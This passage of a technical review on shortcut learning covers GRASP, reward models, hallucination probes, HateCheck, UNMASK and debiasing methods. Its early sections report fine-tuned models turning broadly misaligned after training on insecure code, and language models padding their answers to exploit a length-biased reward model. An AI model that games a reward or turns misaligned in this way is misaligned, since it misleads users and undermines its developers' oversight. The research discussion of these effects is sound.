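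GRASP is a method meant to teach the task without strengthening the persona. It works with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a correction to each of many weight matrices.

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. In each correction table, find the single strongest pattern of change. In mathematical terms, these are the leading singular vectors u and v.
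3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, remove the part of the proposed change, g, that follows this pattern:

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The angle brackets measure how strongly g follows the pattern. The method needs no labels for the persona. It assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, so its effects add up, while a varied task spreads over many directions. With a as the strength of the persona's push, m as the strength of the average task signal and r as the number of directions over which the task spreads, the match between the pattern found and the persona is at least

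1 − 2m / (a√r) − a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows

A match of 1 is perfect. If the persona's push is five times as strong as the task signal and the task spreads over 16 directions, the guaranteed match is 0.9 for a very large dataset. If the two are equally strong and the task spreads over four directions, the guaranteed match is zero. GRASP blocks only new changes, so the original model keeps whatever it had already learned along the removed pattern.

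| Experiment | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | misaligned answers, incoherent ones included | – | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | misaligned answers, coherent ones only | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | insecure programs on new coding prompts | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | misaligned answers, coherent ones only | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
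| Political drift | probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Political drift | quality of financial advice (0 to 5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The insecure-code experiment used a 32-billion-parameter coding model and 100 answers to each of eight questions. The gap between 59.1% and 4.0% means most of the answers counted as misaligned were also incoherent. The drop to zero is still striking because the model kept nearly everything it had learned about the task.

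The other two experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The one on political drift fine-tuned it on 3,407 Reddit documents about money, 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model leaned further right on topics such as immigration and healthcare. GRASP removed a little over half of this drift. It also produced better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning, but the model without any fine-tuning scored higher than both.

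### Is emergent misalignment really a shortcut?

The strongest evidence for the proposal is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. When they presented the same insecure code as educational material, broad misalignment did not appear. The code alone therefore cannot be the cause, and the intention behind it matters.

But this result also fits a simpler explanation. Someone who secretly gives a user dangerous code is doing harm, and a model trained to imitate this may generalise to other kinds of harm. On this view, the malice is part of what the examples demonstrate rather than a spurious feature, and presenting the code as educational removes it.

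The proposal also uses "shortcut" more broadly than usual. In the website's data, the word "gay" makes one label more likely than another, but the malicious persona occurs in every example of insecure code, so it cannot predict anything within that dataset. This case resembles underspecification, where the data do not determine which of several rules a model should learn.

Soligo and colleagues, whose earlier work Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite, found that a single direction in a model's internal numbers governs emergent misalignment across different fine-tuned models. This supports the assumption behind GRASP, but it would be equally true if fine-tuning had only strengthened a general harmful tendency that the model already had. GRASP's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because removing the dominant direction would work in both cases.

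Some indirect evidence suggests that the two faults behave differently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned seven open models (two versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, plus Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B) to have various faults. These included emergent misalignment and a shortcut in restaurant reviews, where a mention of "ambiance" went with certain ratings. The researchers then applied consistency training, which trains a model to give consistent answers when the prompt or the way of generating answers changes. Methods that used the model's own answers as new training labels reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs, but reduced the review shortcut in only 50%, the rate expected by chance.

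If emergent misalignment were an ordinary shortcut, one might expect the two faults to respond more similarly. But they came from different training data, and two ordinary shortcuts might also respond differently. Africa and Mani did not set out to test the proposal.

Even if the proposal is right, GRASP may not suit the website's filter. Labeling comments "toxic" or "not toxic" is a much narrower task than writing code or giving advice, so the strongest pattern of change could be the task itself. Examples containing the word "gay" also don't all push the weights in the same direction, because the harmless comments counteract the toxic ones.

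### Reward models and hallucination detectors

Developers often attach small classifiers to large language models, and these classifiers can have the same trouble with limited labels as any other. A reward model, for instance, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

A common way to build one assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

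P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If people chose the longer answer in 80% of a small set of comparisons, and the reward model learned only length, it must score longer answers ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 points higher to match that 80%. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers. Training therefore pushes the language model toward texts that exploit the shortcut, whereas an ordinary filter only receives such texts when they happen to be in its input.

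Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on preferences taught models only to write longer answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats such faults in reward models as shortcuts.

Hallucination detectors are meant to recognise when a language model has made something up. Some measure how certain the model is. Others use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers for answers labelled true or false by people or programs. If most of the false answers in a small labelled set concerned sport, a probe could learn to recognise sport rather than falsehood. A probe can also fail because of shortcuts in the language model's own training data.

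Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with invented biographies of 20,000 people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. The person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on some of the biographies and also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B.

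Several detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but nearly all became much less reliable as ρ approached 0.9. At that level, a guess from the surname is right at least nine times out of ten, so high confidence is usually justified, but the model is just as confident in the remaining cases, where the guess is wrong. Wang and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that any model that generalises well will pick up such a correlation. Detection would be easy with a model that only memorised its training data, but such a model could hardly answer any new questions.

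They also fine-tuned models to reply "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. As ρ rose, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about people they did know. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as those with 100 million.

To test existing models, Wang and colleagues asked factual questions and measured how often the names in each question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as the names in the model's answer. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, most detectors did barely better than chance where this overlap was highest. The researchers could not inspect the internal numbers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 through the companies' services, so they measured only stated confidence and agreement among ten answers, both of which rose with the overlap.

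Shared articles are only a rough sign of a spurious correlation. A wrong answer from the right article, such as the name of a prizewinner's colleague, may be hard to detect simply because it resembles the correct answer.

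## How can one tell that a model relies on a shortcut?

A filter's operator can look for a shortcut in the training data, in the model's decisions, or in its performance on text from other sources. The training data can show that a shortcut is available, but only testing the model can show that it uses the shortcut. Its performance on text from other sources shows how much harm the shortcut does.

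### Looking for shortcuts in the data

An operator can calculate the z-statistic for each word, compare the lengths of texts with different labels, and train a classifier on length alone or on half of each input. If such a classifier is more accurate than guessing on held-out texts, length or that half of the input contains information about the label.

A low score from a classifier given only the hypothesis does not show that the dataset is free of shortcuts. Such a classifier cannot detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, which is the shortcut that misled BERT on HANS.

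A high score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that a model trained on the full input uses the shortcut, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, chose 300 pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara.

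A model that ignored the premise would keep the old label and get nearly all of these pairs wrong. RoBERTa got 73% right, so it did use the premise. But its accuracy was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the hypothesis may still have had too much influence on some decisions.

### Replacing half of the input

Rewriting premises by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test. They take a pair that the model labels as entailment or contradiction and replace its premise with one from another pair chosen at random. The two sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, so the label should change to neutral. The score is the share of predictions that change.

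To check this assumption, they examined 50 altered examples from each of ten datasets. The correct label had changed in 98% to 100% of the text examples and in 92% and 96% of the examples from two datasets with images. How much the tested models relied on half of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3's answers depended less on the replaced half as the number of examples in its prompt grew, even though its accuracy on ordinary test data improved.

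However, random replacement is an easy test because a model could pass it by predicting "neutral" whenever two sentences share no words, which is itself a shortcut.

### Contrast sets

A contrast set contains a test example and one or more slightly edited versions of it, usually with a different correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* and had researchers who knew each dataset well write the edits. The edits are small enough to leave most accidental clues in place, so a model that relies on those clues will tend to repeat its original answer.

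The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. If each set has two versions with opposite labels, a model that ignores every edit gets exactly one right in each set, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
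| Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

People labelled 94.3% of the original film reviews correctly and 93.9% of the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. If the model's 93.8% accuracy also holds for the 488 reviews that the researchers edited, it rarely got both versions of a review wrong. In that case, it must have given the same label to both versions of about a fifth of the reviews, even though the edits had reversed their meaning.

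For most datasets, writing an edit took one to three minutes, so a website could produce 100 edited comments in two to five hours. Testing a model on them can reveal a weakness but can't prove that the model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

Automatic editing is faster but causes false alarms. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, tested a small model that scored 89.8% on SNLI and 74.9% on 14,363 automatically edited pairs. In one example, friends hike up "a rocky mountain trail", and the edited hypothesis, which puts them on "a forest trail", is labelled a contradiction. But a mountain trail can run through a forest, so the model was not clearly wrong when it failed to predict contradiction. Some of the 15-point drop may come from such labels.

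Edits to comments have similar problems. Replacing "gay" with "tall" works well in "I am a gay man" but turns "gay marriage" into nonsense. In an attack on gay people, the same replacement can change the correct label, because many definitions of hate speech do not cover attacks on tall people.

### HateCheck

Functional tests examine one ability at a time. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* from 29 such tests with 3,728 short English texts in total. They chose what to test by reviewing research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them. Five people labelled each text, and the researchers removed any text that fewer than four of them gave the intended label.

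They tested two BERT models, fine-tuned on the same two collections of tweets that Sap and colleagues used, and two commercial services, Perspective API and SiftNinja. The table shows the share of texts that each classified correctly:

| Test | Texts | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 2,563 | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
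| All harmless texts | 1,165 | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 126 | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Praise for a group | 189 | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 173 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Swearing without hate | 100 | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

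Three of the four systems flagged most statements that reject or condemn hate. They seem to have reacted to a group's name together with hostile words and ignored how the rest of the sentence changes the meaning. Yet they almost never flagged harmless swearing, so not every strong word triggered a false alarm.

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless texts mean little, because it labelled almost everything harmless. This is why each harmless test needs a hateful counterpart.

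Accuracy also varied between sentences that differed only in the group they named. The first BERT model correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. The second did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37.1%. The two models have the same design, so their training data probably explain much of the difference.

A model can fail a test without relying on a shortcut, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. It may have learned a misleading rule, but it may also be unable to process negation, or its training set may have contained no examples of people condemning hate. A model that passes may still do poorly in use. The models that Tonneau and colleagues studied did far better on HateCheck than on a day of real tweets. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, but omits reclaimed slurs because most of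 those languages have no direct equivalents.

### UNMASK

Functional tests find only weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. *UNMASK* automates the search for possible shortcuts and then tests whether a particular model uses them. The procedure had four steps on MNLI.

1. GPT-4o read batches of examples without their labels and proposed patterns that should not matter for the task. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation". Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced 625 proposals to 172.
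2. A program applied these rules to 5,000 labelled pairs and used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if pattern and label were unrelated. It corrected for the number of tests and kept only associations that also appeared in a separate 30% of the data. From these it selected ten rules.
3. The program then looked at conflicting examples that contain the pattern. A rule passed if the model predicted the suggested label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
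4. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The rule itself confirmed the removal, and a second language model labelled the new text without seeing the original label. The pattern counted as used if its removal lowered the model's average probability for the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

All ten rules passed the third step for both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results in each of three training runs. The table lists six of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

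| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| The sentences share over half their words | entailment | 3.2 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | confirmed | confirmed |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | confirmed | not confirmed |
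| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

The strongest correlation in the data was the only one that the procedure could not confirm on either model. *UNMASK* presents this as a sign that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a pattern, which is true, but this case is weak evidence for it. The pattern is rare, so the test had only 27 pairs of original and edited texts. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some confirmed patterns did, and a test with so few pairs would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time.

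The evidence from RoBERTa is stronger. For the pattern with the odds ratio of 5.4, the edits in 78 pairs had almost no effect on RoBERTa but clearly affected BERT. Two models trained on the same data can therefore use different correlations in it, so an operator who changes the model has to test again.

On two collections of film reviews, the procedure found words such as "excellent" that were strongly associated with a label. Thirteen of the 20 rules occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. On average, removing a pattern changed the probability by less than one percentage point. *UNMASK* explains that such words express the opinion the model is supposed to recognise. A simpler possible explanation is that the model relies on many favourable words in the same review, so removing one has little effect.

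On CivilComments, the edits confirmed all ten rules on both models. Six rules contained names of groups, although the procedure had no information about which groups the comments mentioned. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which shows that the models use these words. That may not be a mistake, since an insult is often a good reason to call a comment toxic.

An edit can change the correct label, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely", though a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits had kept it. By default, an edit removes all the patterns that occur together, so the measured effect may overstate what any one of them contributes. When the edits on CivilComments removed only one pattern at a time, the rule for interjections no longer passed on BERT.

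The rules can also help correct a model, because they divide the training data into groups without human annotation. For CivilComments, the researchers retrained only the model's last layer, using groups of equal size. For MNLI, they used a second, simple model with only the patterns as input, so that the main model learned less from examples the patterns already explain.

| Test | Model | Standard training | Best correction |
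|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| HANS | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

The CivilComments results match the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with BERT and hand-labelled groups. But no correction was best on both tasks, and retraining only the last layer did not help on MNLI.

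The website could afford the procedure, which cost about $10 in model fees for MNLI, but the procedure might still miss the word "gay". With 8 toxic and 2 harmless comments containing the word, the odds ratio is 4.1, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of at least 5.2% before any correction for multiple tests. The 30% of the data set aside for confirmation would contain only about three comments with the word.

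### Tracing a shortcut inside the model

Editing a text can show that a feature changes a model's output, but not how. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced how this happens inside GPT-2, an early language model. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then fine-tuned the model to classify the reviews.

The names appeared in only 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews, but inserting the actor from the negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%, and inserting the actor from the positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%. A misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when each actor appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, as "gay" does in the running example.

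To find the parts responsible for the shortcut, the researchers ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a neutral one. They then copied internal values from the second run into the first, one component at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. The largest changes came from a few attention heads in the later layers. Attention heads move information from some words in the text to others. Earlier layers retrieved information about the name, and these heads carried it to the position where the model produces its answer.

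This route accounted for a little over half of the harm to positive reviews, so the shortcut also used other parts of the model.

Eshuijs and colleagues turned the finding into a method for locating suspicious words, called head-based token attribution. The score of a word is

Σ (attention the head pays to the word) × (how far the information it takes from the word favours one label)

The method sums over the attention heads that have a strong direct effect on the model's answer. It needs one run of the model per text, whereas LIME, an older method that deletes words and measures how the prediction changes, needed 3,000. The new method also separated planted names from neutral ones more clearly than LIME did.

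Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points with the heads on and 6 points with them off. Switching the heads off changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point. But the experiment covered only one kind of planted shortcut in one small model. A high score can also mislead, because a model may store the result of processing a whole sentence at the final full stop. The full stop would then receive the high score, even though the result depended on every word.

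### Good calibration can hide a shortcut

An operator might hope that a filter with trustworthy confidence scores has learned trustworthy rules. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure sorts predictions into bands of similar confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

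A model that relies on a shortcut can be perfectly calibrated on held-out data. Suppose 80% of ambiguous comments that contain "gay" are toxic, compared with 20% of those that do not. A filter that uses only this word is 80% confident in each prediction and right 80% of the time, so its calibration error on the held-out split is zero. Once the word no longer predicts toxicity, the filter is still 80% confident but right only half the time, so its calibration error rises to 0.3.

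Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five language models fine-tuned on eight tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if one of the three words that most influenced it was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. On a collection of news articles, calibration error was only 0.01, yet 92% to 97% of predictions relied on a shortcut by this definition.

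One study concludes that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. Its hate speech results don't fit that pattern, since more than 91% of predictions met its definition of shortcut use despite poor calibration, with errors of 0.36 to 0.48. The definition also counts "awesome" as a shortcut to a positive label, although the word is often good evidence for that label. The study therefore supports only the narrower warning that a low calibration error does not rule out shortcuts.

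### Measuring the cost

A classifier may score lower on text from another source for reasons other than a shortcut, such as a different base rate. Editing the new text and running the classifier again can show how many of the errors come from the shortcut. Suppose a website receives 50 harmless comments containing "gay" in a week. Its filter flags 20 of them, but only 5 after the operator replaces "gay" with a neutral word that fits the sentence. The word therefore accounts for about 15 wrongly flagged comments a week.

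### How many test texts are enough?

Fifty comments give only a rough estimate. If a model gets a share p of n independent test texts right, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

| Test texts from the group | 95% interval at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | ± 25 points |
| 30 | ± 14 points |
| 100 | ± 8 points |
| 246 | ± 5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |

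HateCheck's test of harmless words that look like slurs has only 30 texts. The two BERT models and Perspective classified 20, 21 and 19 of them correctly (66.7%, 70.0% and 63.3%), and these differences are too small to establish which system is better. In *UNMASK*, the MNLI group with the lowest accuracy, neutral pairs with a negation, has only 87 examples. Three corrections tied there at 77.01% on RoBERTa because each averaged 67 correct answers.

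The formula fails when a model makes no mistakes, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A filter that gets all 30 texts right could still have a true error rate of up to about 9.5%, since a filter with that rate would get 30 in a row right about 5% of the time.

Worst-group accuracy needs extra caution because it is the lowest of several uncertain scores. If a filter were exactly 80% accurate on each of 16 groups and the test had 30 texts per group, chance alone would typically bring the lowest score down to around 67%, and the filter would appear to do badly on one group.

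Templates also make a test look larger than it is. Many HateCheck tests have 140 texts, probably made by putting each of seven group names into 20 sentences. If a model reacts only to the sentence and not to the name, it gives the same answer for all seven versions, and the test provides only 20 independent results. At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval would then be about 18 points either way instead of 7.

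## What works when only a small dataset is available?

The operator of a small website can change the data, change how the filter learns from it, or do without training. Researchers have tested most remedies on collections of more than 100,000 texts. A method that works at that scale may fail on a set of 400 comments in which only two harmless comments contain the word "gay".

### Writing examples that contradict the shortcut

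The simplest remedy is to collect conflicting examples deliberately, for instance by searching for "gay" and labelling the matches. If the site has too few such comments, people can edit existing comments to create more. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

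Such an edit reverses the label but leaves irrelevant words in place. If the website's operator edited all ten comments containing "gay" in this way, the eight toxic ones would become harmless and the two harmless ones toxic. Together with the originals, there would be ten toxic and ten harmless comments, so "gay" would no longer predict the label.

Kaushik and colleagues compared two training sets of about 3,400 reviews. One contained only original reviews, and the other contained 1,707 originals and an edited version of each. The table shows accuracy for a simple word-based classifier and for BERT:

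| Test texts | Word-based, originals only | Word-based, with edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The edits lowered scores by one or two points on ordinary film reviews and raised them by two to six points on text from other sources. Across five types of model and three outside sources, the set with edits did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also required more work, since each edit took about five minutes, while film reviews usually come with a rating that supplies the label.

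Results for sentence pairs are less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that training on edited pairs improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than training on the same number of unedited pairs.

Joshi and He (2021) explain how counterfactual edits can teach a model to ignore useful words in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating pizza. An editor turns "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". The word "two" now occurs once with each label, so a simple word-based model learns to ignore it. The model then fails on a hypothesis that mentions three children.

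Joshi and He prove for linear models that if label-changing edits alter every core feature, the best classifier gives the spurious features no weight. If the edits alter only some core features, the classifier also gives no weight to the unedited ones, because they stay the same when the label changes, as spurious features do. In a simple case where core and spurious features are equally strong, editing does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal (measured by squared strength).

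They also trained RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs, half of them edited in a single way. When the training edits only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on new insertions but 67.8% on edits that replaced words. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs scored 75.2% on the replacements. Including more kinds of edit, with the total still at 1,400 pairs, raised accuracy on MNLI.

Edited pairs beat the same number of ordinary pairs only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, which is the range that matters for a small website. The benefit also depended on the model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained more extensively, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

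The edits even strengthened an old artefact by raising the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation. On MNLI pairs that break this pattern, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. An operator who edits ten comments should therefore vary the changes. If every toxic comment were made harmless by adding "not", the filter could learn that "not" means harmless.

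A language model can write counterfactual examples in seconds. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) let a model make larger changes than a minimal edit requires. Adding the resulting texts to the training set improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and text from other sources. In some settings, they worked better than human edits.

Machine-written examples can also contain cues that reveal the label, as Proebsting and Poliak found in hypotheses written by GPT-4. If a language model wrote only harmless comments about gay people, its writing style would become a sign of "not toxic". The operator can avoid this by having the model write a toxic and a harmless version of each comment. A few of the edits in *UNMASK* changed a label they were meant to preserve, so the operator should also check every label.

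### Discarding examples

Discarding examples until the groups were the same size worked well in the hair-colour experiment by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, but the small fraction of the training data that was left still contained several thousand photographs.

In the running example, the four groups contain 8, 2, 192 and 198 comments. Cutting each group to two comments, the size of the smallest, leaves only 8 of the 400, far too few to train a classifier to recognise abuse.

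However, the groups don't have to be equal. Discarding six of the eight toxic comments with "gay" is enough to make the word uninformative, which removes the cause of the shortcut and keeps 394 comments. But only four of those contain the word, so the filter has few examples from which to learn how people use it.

Making groups equal in size can bring only a small gain on text, even with plenty of data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report a worst-group accuracy on MNLI of 68.9% with equal-sized groups, compared with 65.9% for standard training on all the data. For hair colour classification, equalising the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 85.6%.

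Balancing several features at once soon becomes impossible. Ten words, each present or absent, and two labels give 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups, about five for every comment the website has. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that, in general, too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much removes information the model needs. They also question whether a balanced dataset is the right goal.

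Equalising only the number of examples per label is much easier. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which doing this before standard training improved accuracy in the worst-performing groups. It helps on CivilComments, where harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by about eight to one. It would not help the website, because 200 of its 400 comments are already toxic.

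### Giving rare groups more weight

Instead of discarding common examples, a developer can make rare ones count for more. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that currently does worst. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where the sum covers the n_g training examples in group g. In standard training, the two harmless comments with "gay" make up 0.5% of the total. In group DRO, they determine the whole objective whenever their average loss is the highest of the four groups.

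Group DRO can fail when a large model memorises the two comments, because their loss then falls to zero without the filter learning anything about other comments. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this happened in large networks. Group DRO worked when they also used a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early, which raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one text task and two image tasks. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also warns that the method can overfit small groups, and notes that it requires a group label for every training example.

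Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, guesses which examples need more weight:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but only for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Add extra copies of these examples to the training set.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set.

On CivilComments, the group on which standard training did worst made up 0.9% of the training data but 7.8% of the collected errors. Step 2 found 96.9% of that group. On MNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the collected errors, so most of the extra copies came from other groups.

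Step 2 is fragile with only 400 comments. A large model that trains slightly too long memorises all the labels, so there are no errors to collect. If training stops too soon, many of the errors have little to do with the shortcut. Mislabelled comments also tend to be among the errors, and step 3 then multiplies them.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko and colleagues, rests on the observation that a model can learn a core feature and still give it too little weight. They trained a network on Waterbirds, where it scored 73.8% in the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, so it had learned to recognise the birds. The method for using such knowledge has three steps:

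1. Train a model on all the training data in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the features into a label.
3. Train a new last layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size.

Because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features, Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that sets many of the new weights to zero. They also repeat step 3 with ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

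The next table compares the three methods. Liu and colleagues report the first three rows and Kirichenko and colleagues the last two:

| Method | Where it needs group labels | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | choosing settings | 57.4% | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| JTT | choosing settings | 69.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | all training data, choosing settings | 69.9% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
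| Standard training | none | 55.6% | 92.1% | 65.9% |
| DFR | held-out set, for the last layer and choosing settings | 70.1% | 87.2% | 74.7% |

All three methods improved worst-group performance on CivilComments by at least 11 points. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone did about as well as group DRO on that dataset.

DFR suits a website with little data better than group DRO does, because only the last layer depends on the balanced set. The operator could train the model on the original 400 comments, then search for more comments with "gay" to fill the rare groups. Without new comments, the balanced set would again contain only eight comments. DFR also cannot recover a feature that the model has lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that networks sometimes discard important information before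 the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on features from all layers.

### The hidden need for group labels

JTT needs no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used held-out examples with group labels to choose its settings, such as the number of extra copies. They chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. When they used average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on hair colour.

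The labelled held-out set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, 119 pictures worked as well as the full set, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

If the groups are defined by a word such as "gay", a text search can label them by finding every comment that contains the word. If they are defined by a dialect or a style of writing, somebody has to read the comments to label them. Groups can't be labeled at all for a shortcut that nobody suspects.

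Even free labels help little if the group is tiny. Suppose the operator sets aside both harmless comments with "gay" for choosing the settings. A filter that is right about half of all such comments gets both right a quarter of the time. If the operator tries ten settings and each produces a filter of this quality, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

if their errors are independent. The choice of settings would then be close to random.

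### Classifiers that model the whole text

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label and chooses the label under which the text is most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build one for text by putting a marker for the label at the start of each comment and training a language model to predict the words that follow:

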